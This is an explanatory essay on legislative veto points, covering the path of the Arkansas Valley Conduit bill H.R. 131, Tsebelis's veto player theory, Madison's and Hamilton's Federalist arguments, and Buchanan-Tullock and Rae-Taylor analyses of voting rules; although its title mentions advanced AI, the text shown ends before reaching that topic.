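# Veto points as protection against error, haste and tyranny: the defenses, the objections and the case of advanced AI

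## What is a veto point, and what is it said to protect against?

A veto point is a stage in a decision process at which someone can stop a proposal. In most democracies, a new law has to get past several of them: a committee, one or two legislative chambers, and often a president. A refusal at any one leaves the existing law in place. The idea is much older than the term. The political scientist George Tsebelis notes in *Veto Players* (2002) that Montesquieu and James Madison both valued a second legislative chamber because each chamber could refuse what the other wanted. Defenders of veto points say they keep governments from doing harm, while critics object that they block nearly all action, including attempts to fix existing problems.

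### One bill's path through Congress

In 1962 the US Congress authorized the Arkansas Valley Conduit, a 130-mile pipeline to bring clean water to southeastern Colorado, where the groundwater in many towns contains radium and uranium. It is still unfinished, largely because the towns cannot afford their 35 percent share of the cost. A bill, H.R. 131, would have given them longer to repay the federal government, at a lower interest rate in cases of hardship. The floor debate in the Congressional Record (2026) covers how far the bill got.

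The bill began in the House Committee on Natural Resources, which approved it. Most bills do not get this kind of attention, and a committee can kill a bill by doing nothing. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman 2024) traced bills in the three Congresses between 2017 and 2023. In each, more than 700 House-passed bills reached the Senate. Between 56 and 61 percent died without any Senate action, not even a hearing, and 28 percent became law on their own.

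H.R. 131 passed the full House by voice vote in July 2025 and went to the Senate, where a minority can filibuster a bill by refusing to let debate end. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill that a majority supports. They can usually try more than once, because senators can filibuster the motion to take a bill up and then the bill itself (Congressional Research Service, *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*). Most legislation is subject to the 60-vote rule, though nominations and a special type of budget bill are exempt. Greene reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (2026) that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, but they will still need Republican votes for most of what they want to pass.

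The Constitution contains no such rule. The Senate adopted a two-thirds threshold for ending debate in 1917 and lowered it to three-fifths in 1975, according to the U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture*. Fifty-one senators could abolish the threshold by setting a new precedent, so it lasts only as long as the majority it constrains chooses to keep it. Majorities of both parties have done so, as Mesa recounts in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (2026). Two Democrats blocked a partial change in 2022, and in 2026 the Republican leader told President Trump, who wanted the rule gone, that there weren't enough votes to abolish it.

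It is hard to count how many bills the filibuster stops. Volden and Wiseman found that only 2 to 5 percent of House-passed bills died on the Senate floor, but the filibuster probably also stopped some of the bills that died in committee, because Senate leaders have little reason to spend floor time on a bill that cannot reach 60 votes.

H.R. 131 had no such trouble. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025, but Trump vetoed it later that month, saying that it would make federal taxpayers bear more of the project's cost, as Wilson reported in *Trump Vetoes Bill to Help Complete Arkansas Valley Water Pipeline* (2025). Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. On January 8, 2026, the House voted 248 to 177 to override, according to the Kiowa County Press' *US House sustains Trump vetoes of water projects in Colorado, Florida*. Two-thirds of the 425 members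 voting would have been 284, so the bill failed even though a majority of the House still supported it.

If the bill had stalled at any stage, it could have run out of time. The University of Central Florida's *Bills and Resolutions in Congress* notes that bills lapse if they have not become law when a two-year Congress ends. Their sponsors must then start again, so anyone who can delay a bill for long enough can stop it.

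### Points, players and later checks

The status quo is the policy or legal position that continues if nobody makes a decision. For the Colorado towns, it was the old repayment terms. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Tsebelis counts three in the United States: the House, the Senate and the president. A committee is a veto point but not a separate veto player in this count, because the full chamber can bypass it. A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority before a change can pass, such as the three-fifths needed to end debate in the Senate or the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

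A supermajority rule can give a veto to a group that is not a formal institution. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, argues that the filibuster in effect gives one to the minority party, which almost always has the 41 Senate seats needed to block a bill. Tsebelis uses this to explain the political scientist David Mayhew's finding that Congress passed about as many important laws when control of the House, Senate and presidency was split between the parties as when one party held all three. If every major bill needs some votes from the other party anyway, winning all three institutions changes less than one would expect.

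An election can open or close a veto point while the constitution stays the same. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, compared how doctors' associations fought national health insurance and related controls in Sweden, France and Switzerland. The Swedish doctors seemed strong, since they were the scarcest of the three professions and over 90 percent of them belonged to a single association, but they lost the most. The Swedish government had secure majorities in both chambers, so nobody at a later stage would overturn its decisions. French governments of the 1940s and 1950s had no stable majority, and doctors could win concessions in parliament. Swiss opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had already passed, and by 1970 Switzerland still had no national health insurance. Immergut concluded that the power to veto lay in the political system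 and not in the medical profession.

Courts and elections differ from veto points, at least in the usual American case, because they act after a law is passed. A court can strike the law down, and voters can remove the legislators who wrote it. Both can judge the law by its effects, which nobody at a veto point can do, but by then the law has been in force and any damage has been done. Repealing a law also changes the status quo, so a new majority elected by the voters has to get its repeal through the same veto points.

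Tsebelis draws the line differently, counting a court as an additional veto player when it interprets the constitution, because an ordinary majority cannot overrule it. *Designing Checks and Balances* (Dragu, Fan and Kuklinski 2014) likewise applies its model of mutual vetoes to constitutional review. This view is reasonable, since lawmakers who expect a court to annul a bill will change it beforehand. Tsebelis cites French parliamentary majorities that copied the constitutional court's exact wording into their laws for this reason. The distinction between checks before and after a decision is still worth keeping, because only a check that comes before can prevent the harm a law does until it is undone.

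Vetoes on legislation can also move decisions to the courts. When the House, the Senate and the president cannot agree on a new statute, they also cannot override a judge's reading of the old one. Tsebelis thinks this is why the Supreme Court rather than Congress made some of the largest changes in postwar American life, beginning with school desegregation.

### What one more veto player does

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), Tsebelis starts from the set of policies that each veto player prefers to the status quo. A policy can replace the status quo only if it is in every player's set, and the policies that meet this condition form the winset. The theory's central result is that adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged but can never enlarge it, because the new winset contains only those policies in the old one that the new player also prefers to the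 status quo.

Suppose a line measures spending on some program, and three veto players have ideal points at 2, 5 and 8. Each player prefers policies nearer to their own ideal point. A player with ideal point *a* will accept a move away from the status quo *q* only if the new policy lies between *q* and 2*a* − *q*, the point equally far from *a* on the other side. The end points are excluded because the player gains nothing by moving there.

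| Status quo | Player at 2 accepts | Player at 5 accepts | Player at 8 accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | between 0 and 4 | between 0 and 10 | between 0 and 16 | between 0 and 4 |
| 4 | between 0 and 4 | between 4 and 6 | between 4 and 12 | nothing |
| 10 | between −6 and 10 | between 0 and 10 | between 6 and 10 | between 6 and 10 |

If the status quo is 4, the player at 2 wants less spending and the other two want more, so no change can pass. If the status quo is 0, all three want more, and any policy between 0 and 4 can pass. The result depends on who makes the proposal. The player at 2 would propose 2, while the player at 5 would propose just under 4, the most the player at 2 would accept.

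The player at 5 makes no difference to what can pass, so removing that column leaves the last one unchanged in every row. If the players at 2 and 8 both prefer some policy to the status quo, anyone between them does too. Tsebelis says that the outer players "absorb" the one in the middle. But adding a player at 1, with the status quo at 0, shrinks the range of possible changes from between 0 and 4 to between 0 and 2. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor guide to how hard change is, since two bodies that disagree sharply can block far more than three whose members think alike.

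Vetoes protect only some status quos. In this example, any status quo from 2 to 8 is safe because any move would make at least one player worse off. Every player would accept some change to a status quo outside that range, although the most reluctant player still limits how far it moves. Tsebelis does not take sides on whether the protected policies deserve protection. Stability is welcome once a country has established civil rights, but it was not welcome in South Africa under minority rule. Tsebelis also points out that blocking a proposal does not always keep things as they are, because the result of no decision is sometimes a new and worse situation, for instance after an economic shock.

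Real legislatures are more flexible than the model of players on a line implies. The House and the Senate each have many members, and a different majority can form for each proposal, so small changes may pass even when the status quo lies between the players. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed in the 1990s while modest health measures later passed. Players can also accept a loss on one issue in return for a gain on another, which the simple model leaves out. Such trades seem to be growing more important. Volden and Wiseman found that 36 Senate bills that got beyond committee became law inside larger packages in the Congress of 2017–2019, compared with 102 in that of 2021–2023. Over the same period, the share of Senate bills that got beyond committee but died in the Senate fell from 49 to 37 percent. Bundling gets bills past veto points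 but reduces scrutiny, because members vote on the whole package and much of the bargaining happens out of sight.

### Two kinds of mistake

Anyone who can stop a proposal can err by letting a harmful one pass (false approval) or by blocking a beneficial one (false rejection). An extra veto player cannot pass a change that the others would have stopped, so it never adds false approvals, but it may add false rejections by blocking good changes that the others would have passed. In *Cheer Up, Americans! Gridlock and Bureaucrats Actually Improve Our Politics* (Andrews, 2015), the economist Steven Callander said that because no individual in the American system has enough power to make big changes, a lot of bad things never happen, and neither do a lot of good ones. He thought that the United States had benefited from this trade-off overall.

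It is often hard to tell whether a veto was a mistake and, if so, which kind. Supporters of H.R. 131 considered its defeat a false rejection. Eighteen of the 39 communities on the pipeline's route were failing federal drinking water standards, and the bill's sponsor told the House that Congress's budget office expected no measurable increase in federal spending. Trump considered the bill a burden on taxpayers. The vote totals cannot show who was right, because that depends on what the bill would have done. The mistake is clear in other cases, such as the filibusters that Southern senators used for decades against civil rights bills, including bills against lynching. The Senate did not overcome a filibuster to pass a major civil rights law until 1964.

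Defenders of veto points make four claims. The first is that veto points reduce error, because someone is more likely to notice what is wrong with a measure if several bodies must examine it. The second is that they prevent haste, since delay gives tempers time to cool and information time to arrive, which matters most when a decision cannot be undone. The third is that they guard against tyranny by stopping a majority from trampling a minority and a ruler from gathering all power. The fourth is that they slow capture, the use of public power for a narrow interest at the public's expense, because a lobby that wants a favor has to win over several bodies instead of one. Each claim can fail without the others failing. The capture claim already looks weaker than the rest, because Immergut's Swiss doctors wanted to prevent a law and needed only one veto point to do it.

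Critics argue that veto points cause decay, because vetoes accumulate and each protects whatever already exists, until a government can no longer fix laws that have stopped working. Francis Fukuyama calls this condition vetocracy. Tsebelis describes a further stage, in which a presidential system is so unable to solve its problems that a military regime replaces it.

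## What did Madison and Hamilton expect checks on law-making to do?

James Madison and Alexander Hamilton wrote most of *The Federalist*, the newspaper essays of 1787 and 1788 in which they and John Jay urged New York to ratify the proposed US Constitution. Their case for a second chamber and a presidential veto rested heavily on the factual claim that American legislatures made too many laws and changed them too often. But both men attacked rules that let a minority block the majority, and Hamilton wanted a president who could act fast.

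### Too many laws in the states, too little action in Congress

Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, the thirteen states made most of the laws, and Congress depended on them for money and soldiers. In April 1787, shortly before the convention that wrote the new Constitution, Madison listed the system's faults in a memorandum, *Vices of the Political System of the United States*. Three of the faults were in the states' laws. First, there were too many laws. The states had filled as many pages with them since independence as in the century before it, and Madison thought the useful part of even the shortest code would fit into a tenth of the space. Second, the laws changed too fast. Legislatures repealed them before anyone could judge how they worked, and sometimes before people in remote districts had heard of them.

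The third fault, injustice, worried Madison most. The states had issued paper money and let debtors pay late, at the expense of creditors at home and in other states. Madison thought prudence, reputation and religion were all too weak to restrain a majority that wanted such laws. Concern for reputation fails because the majority's own opinion sets the standard. A Rhode Island assemblyman who voted for paper money did not care how the policy looked in France, or even in Massachusetts, as long as it was popular at home.

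Madison had the opposite complaint about Congress. "The perverseness of particular States" could defeat canals and other works that everyone would use, because the works needed those states' consent. He also thought no one could expect thirteen independent legislatures to carry out what Congress decided. Every measure would burden some states more than others, each state would exaggerate its own burden, and even willing states would hold back because they did not trust the rest to comply.

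The evidence of excessive law-making came from the states, while the national government had suffered from too little law-making. Madison and Hamilton nevertheless used the states' experience to justify checks on the new national Congress, because they assumed that once it had real powers it would behave as the state legislatures had. This assumption was reasonable, but nobody could test it in 1788.

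### Factions, and officials who abuse power

In *The Federalist 10* (1787), Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens whose shared passion or interest sets them against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. He spent little time on minority factions, which may "clog the administration" but cannot turn their wishes into law because the majority can outvote them. A majority faction can pass the laws it wants, and Madison's remedy was a large country. He argued that a large country contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share one unjust aim, and people who do share it have more trouble finding one another and acting together.

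None of this involves a veto point. Veto points even weaken the first half of the argument, because outvoting a minority faction works only if the majority can act. A minority with a veto can keep an unjust law in force, even though it cannot pass one.

Madison's definition of a faction also has a problem. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that nobody admits to opposing the public good, so the definition leaves no room for honest disagreement about what that good is. A Rhode Island debtor, for example, would have called paper money relief. The political scientist Greg Weiner answers in *The Ultimate Justice of the People* that this proves no more than the fact that few prisoners confess their guilt. That is a fair reply, but somebody still has to decide which majorities are factions, and a veto point gives that decision to whoever holds the veto.

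A large republic does not stop officials from abusing their power. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), Madison defined tyranny as the accumulation of all legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands, even elected ones. Critics, citing Montesquieu, had complained that the Constitution blended these powers. Madison replied that Montesquieu's model of liberty was England, where the king could veto any law but could not make one. He argued that Montesquieu had warned against one body holding the whole power of two branches of government.

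Madison argued in *The Federalist 48* (1788) that written boundaries between the departments of government, which he called "parchment barriers", would not be enough. Virginia's constitution required separate departments, yet Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that all power there ended up with the legislature, and that its 173 members could be as oppressive as a single despot. In Pennsylvania, an official review in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had repeatedly broken the state's constitution, for instance by passing laws without first printing them for the public to consider.

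Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788) gives the best-known answer: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The people in each department should have both the means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so. Madison thought the legislature, as the strongest department, should be divided into two chambers chosen in different ways. He thought the weaker executive needed extra protection, but he doubted that an absolute veto would be wise, because a president might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. He also held that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself.

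### The Senate, the veto and Hamilton's wager

Madison argued in *The Federalist 62* (1788) that a second chamber would double the public's security, because two bodies would have to agree to any bad scheme. He thought they would be less likely to agree the more they differed. Tsebelis later made a similar point, that an extra veto player matters only if its preferences differ from those of the existing ones. Madison also expected a smaller chamber with longer terms to resist sudden passions and to know more about legislation than the state assemblies, which lost about half their members at each election.

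Madison wrote most about the harm caused by unstable laws. Merchants will not risk money on a new trade that the legislature may soon ban, and foreign governments lose respect for a country that cannot keep to a plan. Constant change also favors "the sagacious, the enterprising and the moneyed few", who follow each new rule on trade or taxes and profit from it at everyone else's expense. This is an early version of the claim that checks slow the capture of law-making by private interests, although here the advantage comes from the number of changes, regardless of their content.

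The Constitution gave every state two senators regardless of population. Madison had opposed this at the convention but later defended it as a "lesser evil". *The Contradictions of James Madison and, Therefore, of American Constitutionalism*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes the arrangement as a concession to extortion. Madison also saw a benefit in it. Every law would need the support of a majority of the people and then of a majority of the states, which would be an additional obstacle to "improper acts of legislation". He admitted that this check "may in some instances be injurious as well as beneficial". He accepted the risk because the large states could use their power over public money to overcome unreasonable obstruction, and because "the facility and excess of law-making" seemed to be the disease to which American governments were most prone.

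The first reason looks weak today. The House still has its power over money, but Volden and Wiseman found that the Senate ignores most of the bills the House sends it.

The public, like legislators, can make rash decisions. In *The Federalist 63* (1788), Madison recalled that the Athenians had condemned citizens to death on one day and voted them statues on the next. A senate could "suspend the blow" until the public had calmed down. He expected the community's "cool and deliberate sense" to win in the end, so he was arguing for delay. He also wanted the Senate to help with policies that take years to work, because an assembly elected for a short term can neither see them through nor fairly be blamed if they fail.

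Hamilton made a bolder claim for the presidential veto in *The Federalist 73* (1788). He argued that the veto's main purpose was to let presidents defend their office against Congress, and its second was to stop bad laws that a majority had passed through haste, oversight or design. It would help stop such laws because each measure would be examined more times by people in different positions, who were unlikely to all share the same passion or interest at once. This argument did not assume that the president would be wiser than the legislature.

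A veto can stop good laws too, but Hamilton argued that preventing a number of bad laws would "amply" make up for losing a few good ones. Whether it does depends on what share of the vetoed bills are bad and how much good or harm each would do. If a bad law does as much harm as a good law does good, the veto is beneficial when more than half of the bills it stops are bad. If a good law does three times as much good as a bad law does harm, more than three-quarters of them must be bad. Hamilton gave no such figures and relied instead on the value of stability itself. He thought changeable law was the worst defect of American governments, so any institution that tended "to keep things in the same state" would probably do more good than harm.

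Hamilton also expected presidents to use the veto sparingly, since even the far more powerful British king had not refused a law for a very long time. He thought much of the benefit would be invisible, because legislators who feared a veto would not attempt their worst bills. Hamilton wrote that a veto would stand only if more than a third of each house agreed with the president's objections, but more than a third of either house is enough. That is why H.R. 131 failed even though the Senate supported it unanimously.

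### The vetoes they opposed

Three months before he defended the president's veto, Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 22* (1787) that a minority's power to block the majority was "in reality a poison". He was criticizing the Confederation Congress, where each state had one vote and the most important decisions needed nine of the thirteen. When a few delegations stayed away, Congress resembled the Polish diet, a parliament in which a single member could stop all business. Delaware and Rhode Island, which together made up about a sixtieth of the Union, had several times blocked all business in Congress.

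Hamilton wrote that people think such a rule is safe because nothing improper is likely to pass, but they forget "how much good may be prevented". In an emergency the government usually has to do something, so the majority accepts the minority's terms in order to act. The results are delay, intrigue and bad compromises, and sometimes no action.

Requiring a supermajority also makes it cheaper to block a decision through bribery. Hamilton imagined an ally that wanted to keep the United States in a war the country needed to end. If peace required the votes of nine of the thirteen states, the ally could prevent it by bribing five delegations, instead of the seven it would have to bribe if a simple majority were enough.

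In *The Federalist 58* (1788), Madison also rejected a proposal that Congress should need more than a majority for a quorum, and more than a majority of those present for some or all decisions. He granted that this might protect some interests and obstruct hasty measures. But whenever justice or the general good required a new law, he argued, "the power would be transferred to the minority". Even if the rule covered only certain subjects, a minority could use it to escape fair sacrifices or to extort favors in an emergency. The rule would also encourage members to walk out and break the quorum, as some state legislators had already done.

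A week after this essay, Madison welcomed the Senate as an extra obstacle to law-making, and the two positions do not fit together perfectly. Requiring majorities in two differently chosen chambers is different from requiring a supermajority in one. But by Hamilton's count, seven states could form a majority of the states while containing less than a third of the people. Equal representation in the Senate therefore gave a minority much of the power that Madison had just refused it, which may be why he defended equal representation so half-heartedly.

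Hamilton thought vetoes did more harm in the executive than in the legislature. In *The Federalist 70* (1788), he wrote that in a legislature quick decision is "oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement makes members deliberate and checks the majority's excesses. Disagreement in a legislature also ends once a law passes, but disagreement among executives can obstruct a measure from the first step to the last, which could be disastrous in war. Hamilton therefore opposed making the president get a council's consent.

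His second objection was that sharing power makes it hard to assign blame. New York's governor shared the power of appointment with a council, and when they made scandalous appointments each blamed the other, so the public could not tell whom to punish. The same problem arises in Congress, where it can be hard to tell who killed a bill. Hamilton also remarked that people often oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it, but he accepted that a free government has to put up with this in its legislature.

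Hamilton's attack on vetoes in Federalist No. 22 and his praise for one in No. 73 assume different things about the status quo. In No. 22, the country may be stuck in a war or without money, and a veto keeps it there. In No. 73, the present state of things is tolerable and the next law may well make it worse. Both assumptions can be true, but anyone who uses the argument for checks has to show which situation they are in.

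### Did they want delay or denial?

Modern scholars disagree about how to interpret these essays as a whole. The legal scholars Michael Rappaport and John McGinnis hold that the Constitution is fundamentally supermajoritarian. Rappaport explains why in *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution*, a two-part essay for Law & Liberty. Some decisions, such as ratifying a treaty or overriding a veto, explicitly require a two-thirds vote. A very demanding supermajority rule also protects individual rights, which look absolute but can be removed by constitutional amendment. Ordinary laws need only a majority in each chamber, but requiring two chambers and a president to agree works like a weak supermajority rule.

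Rappaport argues that the framers wanted England's limits on popular rule without a king or a hereditary nobility. They replaced the king's absolute veto with one that two-thirds of Congress could override. Impeachments, which the House of Lords tried in England, went to an elected Senate that needed a two-thirds vote to convict.

This is a good description of how the Constitution works, but it does not follow that Congress may add further supermajority rules. In *The Originalist Case Against Congressional Supermajority Voting Rules*, Coenen (2012) argues from the Constitution's text, its structure and how it was understood at the time that a bill passes if and only if it wins a majority. Madison's essay on quorums supports this. The framers named the decisions that needed a two-thirds vote, and the first passage of an ordinary law was not among them.

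The political scientist Douglas Rae questioned in 1975 whether Madison was a theorist of restraint, since he went to the convention to replace a government that could not act. The Virginia Plan, largely Madison's work, proposed something close to a parliamentary system, in which the legislature would choose the executive. Madison also wanted the national legislature to be able to veto state laws, a check that would have strengthened the national government. On this view, some of the Constitution's checks reflect his defeats at the convention. That is plainly true of equal representation in the Senate, but less convincing for the division of the legislature into two chambers, which Madison recommended in Federalist No. 51 as a remedy he believed in.

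Weiner's reading fits more of what Madison wrote. According to Weiner, Madison believed that persistent majorities always prevail, but also that impassioned ones would not prevail in the United States. The two beliefs are compatible if passions fade by themselves, because a majority that lasts has then probably thought about what it wants. Weiner calls this "temporal republicanism". A senator with a six-year term can refuse a popular demand and face the voters after they have cooled. If they still want the same thing, they get it. In *James Madison and the Legitimacy of Majority Factions* (2013), Weiner adds that when Madison had to choose between majority rule and minority rights, he sided with the majority. He defended the legitimacy of the Missouri Compromise of 1820 even though he thought a faction was behind it.

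The dispute matters for the filibuster. In 2021 the Republican Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, defended it with Madison's phrase about improper acts of legislation. Weiner, in *The Filibuster May Be Prudent. It Is Not Madisonian* (2021), replied that Madison wanted to give majorities time to mature rather than thwart them. But under the filibuster, a majority of fewer than 60 senators can lose however long it waits, and the Southern filibusters against civil rights bills went on far longer than any passing passion would last. Weiner was still wary of abolishing the rule, partly because an evenly split Senate had no durable majority for it to block.

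The idea that checks work by delaying laws fits Madison better than Hamilton, who in No. 73 was content for some good laws never to pass. Delay also helps only if people calm down while they wait, since otherwise it just postpones the same decision. Weiner doubts that they still do, because opinions now form instantly and partisan media keep them strong. Madison saw part of this problem, conceding in No. 63 that people in a large country might stay under the influence of "misrepresentations" longer than those in a small one.

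### When the danger is inaction or rule by decree

When the main danger is that a government cannot respond, Hamilton's attack on the Confederation Congress is a better guide than his defense of the veto, partly because there is now so much more federal law. In 1788 Congress had almost no laws to repeal, so a check on legislation mostly prevented new ones. Today the same check also hinders repeal, so it can preserve the excess of law that Madison complained of, along with laws that no longer work. This weakens the argument from excess more than the argument from stability, since merchants still need to know what next year's rules will be.

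Madison's argument is harder to apply to rule by decree, because it assumes an executive with limited power. He told Americans to direct their suspicion at the legislature in a republic where the executive "is carefully limited both in the extent and the duration of its power". Under a hereditary monarch, he said, people rightly fear the executive, and in a direct democracy an ambitious executive might use an emergency to seize power. If a president can do by order what used to take a statute, the limit on the extent of executive power no longer holds, even if the term of office is still four years.

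Checks on legislation don't stop such an order, since it needs no vote in Congress. They can even protect it, because the president can veto a bill that would cancel it. Hamilton wanted laws made slowly and carried out quickly. When the executive also makes the rules, one person can change them overnight, while Congress must still get a bill past every veto point to change them back.

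## How many people should have to agree before a government acts?

Hamilton expected the harm that a veto prevents to outweigh the good it prevents, but he had no way of measuring either. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a method in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which issues will come up or which side will win. Requiring more people to agree protects this person from unwelcome decisions but makes every decision harder to reach. The best rule minimizes the combined burden of unwelcome decisions and the effort of reaching agreement.

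### Why the last few votes cost so much

The external cost of a rule is what a person expects to lose from collective decisions made against their interest. Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* gives the example of a town where any one resident can order street repairs paid for through property taxes. Residents get the full benefit of repairs to their own street but pay only a small part of the cost, so the town spends too much on streets. The more residents who had to agree, the fewer such orders there would be. Only unanimity reduces the external cost to zero, because then everyone can refuse a decision that would hurt them.

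The decision-making cost is the time, effort and bargaining that agreement takes, including the value of agreements that people never reach. It rises slowly at first, then very steeply, as more people must agree. Buchanan and Tullock explain the steep rise by the difficulty of replacing a supporter who demands too much. If a measure needs 51 votes out of 100, the others can turn to the 49 people outside the coalition. If it needs all 100, there is no one else to ask, so each voter can hold out for most of the gain and has a reason to hide what they would accept. Requiring slightly less than unanimity helps a lot. In some towns, for example, any 20 percent of the property owners in an area can block an exception to the zoning rules, so a developer who cannot satisfy one neighbor can try another.

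Getting 51 particular people to agree is much harder than getting any 51 out of 100 to agree. Veto players are like the 51 particular people, because each of them has to agree. A Senate leader who needs a sixtieth vote can approach several senators, but if the House refuses its consent, no other body can give it instead.

### A worked example

Let *q* be the share of voters who must agree. Suppose that for ordinary policy the external cost is 100(1 − *q*), which falls steadily to zero at unanimity. The decision-making cost is 20/(1 − *q*), which starts at 20 and grows without limit as *q* approaches 1. The total cost is lowest where a slightly stricter rule would add as much decision-making cost as it saves in external cost. That happens when 20/(1 − *q*)² = 100, so the best share is about 55 percent.

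Now suppose the decisions could take away people's property or rights, and the external cost is five times as high, at 500(1 − *q*). The best share rises to 80 percent. The table gives the total cost in both cases. Its last column adds to the ordinary policy case a cost of 60*q* for good measures that the rule blocks.

| Share that must agree | Ordinary policy | Rights at stake | Ordinary policy, counting good measures blocked |
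|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 99 | 379 | 117 |
| 50 percent | 90 | 290 | 120 |
| 55 percent | 89 | 269 | 122 |
| Two-thirds | 93 | 227 | 133 |
| 80 percent | 120 | 200 | 168 |
| 90 percent | 210 | 250 | 264 |

For ordinary policy, any share between half and two-thirds costs about the same, but a 90 percent rule more than doubles the cost. Buchanan and Tullock likewise saw nothing special about a simple majority, and thought 51 percent was not much better than 49. But they wanted stricter rules for decisions that could confiscate property or change people's rights, because people would accept a lot of bargaining to protect themselves from such losses. A constitution should therefore have different rules for different decisions. They also thought laws that treat everyone alike need less agreement than laws that single people out.

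The voting rule also affects which activities people should want the government to take on. If leaving an activity in private hands would cost 95, people facing the costs of ordinary policy would hand it to the government only if the rule required between 37 and 68 percent of them to agree. Under a looser rule they would expect too much harm from other voters' decisions, and under a stricter one bargaining would take too much time and effort.

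These results depend on the shape of the two cost curves. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, points out that external costs may stay high until almost everyone must agree, as Buchanan and Tullock suggested for property rights. Each additional vote may also become easier to win as support grows, because undecided voters follow those who have already agreed. If both curves bend this way, the total cost has no low point in the middle, and the best choice is either unanimity or no collective action. The total can also be equally low at several points, in which case comparing costs does not identify a single best rule.

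The method also assumes that people choose the rule without knowing how it will affect them. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that the method has little relevance where one group is permanently dominant, since that group would have no selfish reason to give others an equal say. People can also agree on a rule by mistake. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both welcome a two-thirds rule because each group believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side, which cannot be true of both.

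### Inaction also has a cost

Counting the good measures that a rule blocks lowers the best share of votes to require for ordinary policy from 55 percent to about 29 percent. But Rae noted in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969) that if half the votes or fewer are enough, two opposing groups can both win on the same issue. If 30 percent of voters could pass a law, another 30 percent could repeal it the same day. Such a rule works only where one decision does not exclude another, as when any four of the nine Supreme Court justices can agree to hear a case. For most laws, a simple majority is the lowest workable requirement, and on these figures it is also the best one.

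When rights are at stake, the extra 60*q* lowers the best share only from 80 to 79 percent. But some blocked measures would protect rights, like the civil rights bills that Southern senators filibustered. If the harm from blocking good measures were 400*q*, the best share would fall from 80 percent to 55. Defenders of a strict rule therefore have to show both that a bad decision would do great harm and that failing to act would do much less.

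In their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock treat a failure to act together as a failure to remove an external cost. They also count failed bargains as decision-making costs, so some of the 60*q* may already be in the figure for bargaining. But this method takes the status quo as the starting point for every bargain. In one of their examples of an external cost, a factory's smoke soils the neighbors' laundry. Under unanimity, the owner can veto a limit on smoke, so the neighbors have to pay for cleaner air. If clean air were the status quo, the owner would have to pay them for permission to pollute.

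Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, objected that a unanimity rule would let someone keep a twenty-seventh fur coat rather than help feed another person's sick child. Rae argued that government by everyone's consent is logically impossible, because keeping a policy is also a choice and people will disagree about that too. Early reviewers of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* also complained that the book favored the status quo. In a foreword to the book, the economist Robert Tollison called this complaint shortsighted because the book had inspired so many studies of alternatives to ordinary majority voting, but that influence does not answer the objection.

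### When unwanted change and unwanted stability are equally bad

Rae's 1969 paper compared voting rules by how often a committee member is disappointed, either because a proposal they want fails or because one they oppose passes. Rae assumed that members vote independently, that each is as likely to favor a proposal as to oppose it, and that they care equally about every issue. Under these assumptions, simple majority rule produces the fewest disappointments. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that it is the only rule that does so, and the result is known as the Rae-Taylor theorem.

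In a committee of five, for example, members get their way 69 percent of the time if a proposal needs three votes to pass, 63 percent if it needs four, and 53 percent if it needs all five. Under unanimity, each member can block any change they oppose, but because the other four can do the same, almost none of the changes a member wants will pass.

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that people care equally about every outcome. Rae noted that a conservative would probably mind an unwanted change more than the loss of a wanted one. In the committee of five, requiring four votes becomes better than requiring three once an unwanted change is more than one and a half times as bad, and unanimity becomes the best rule only when it is more than four times as bad. The theorem is therefore compatible with supermajority rules, but only if their defenders can explain why change is so much more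 dangerous than inaction.

Later work relaxes some of Rae's assumptions. Schmitz and Tröger (2011), in *The (sub-)optimality of the majority rule*, found that majority rule is often still best when people feel more strongly about some issues than others, though another rule can be better for everyone when members' gains and losses are correlated. Nakada and colleagues considered what a rule can guarantee if nobody knows how opinions will be distributed. Suppose a committee of nine needs six votes to act, and five members, not always the same ones, favor each proposal. Every proposal fails, and if the majorities rotate evenly, each member gets their way only four times in nine. All nine would get their way more often if the committee always did the opposite of what its rule dictated. The only rules that always avoid this outcome are majority rules that leave no ties, including those that give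 some people's votes more weight.

### Should the status quo get a head start?

Another argument for majority rule depends on fairness, not on how often people get what they want. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Goodin and List (2003) explain in *Special Majorities Rationalized*. The rule must give a result for every possible pattern of votes, treat all voters alike, and treat both options alike (May called this neutrality). It must also respond to votes in the right direction, so that if one person changes sides in a tie, the option they switch to wins.

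A supermajority rule treats voters alike but is not neutral between the options, because a change needs more votes to pass than the status quo needs to survive. The philosopher Brian Barry complained that the status quo could not win the required majority either. Goodin and List examined a rule under which neither option wins without a supermajority. Often neither gets one, and a court or the member states of a federation might then have to settle the matter. Goodin and List also proved that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat both options alike and avoid ties whenever one side has more votes.

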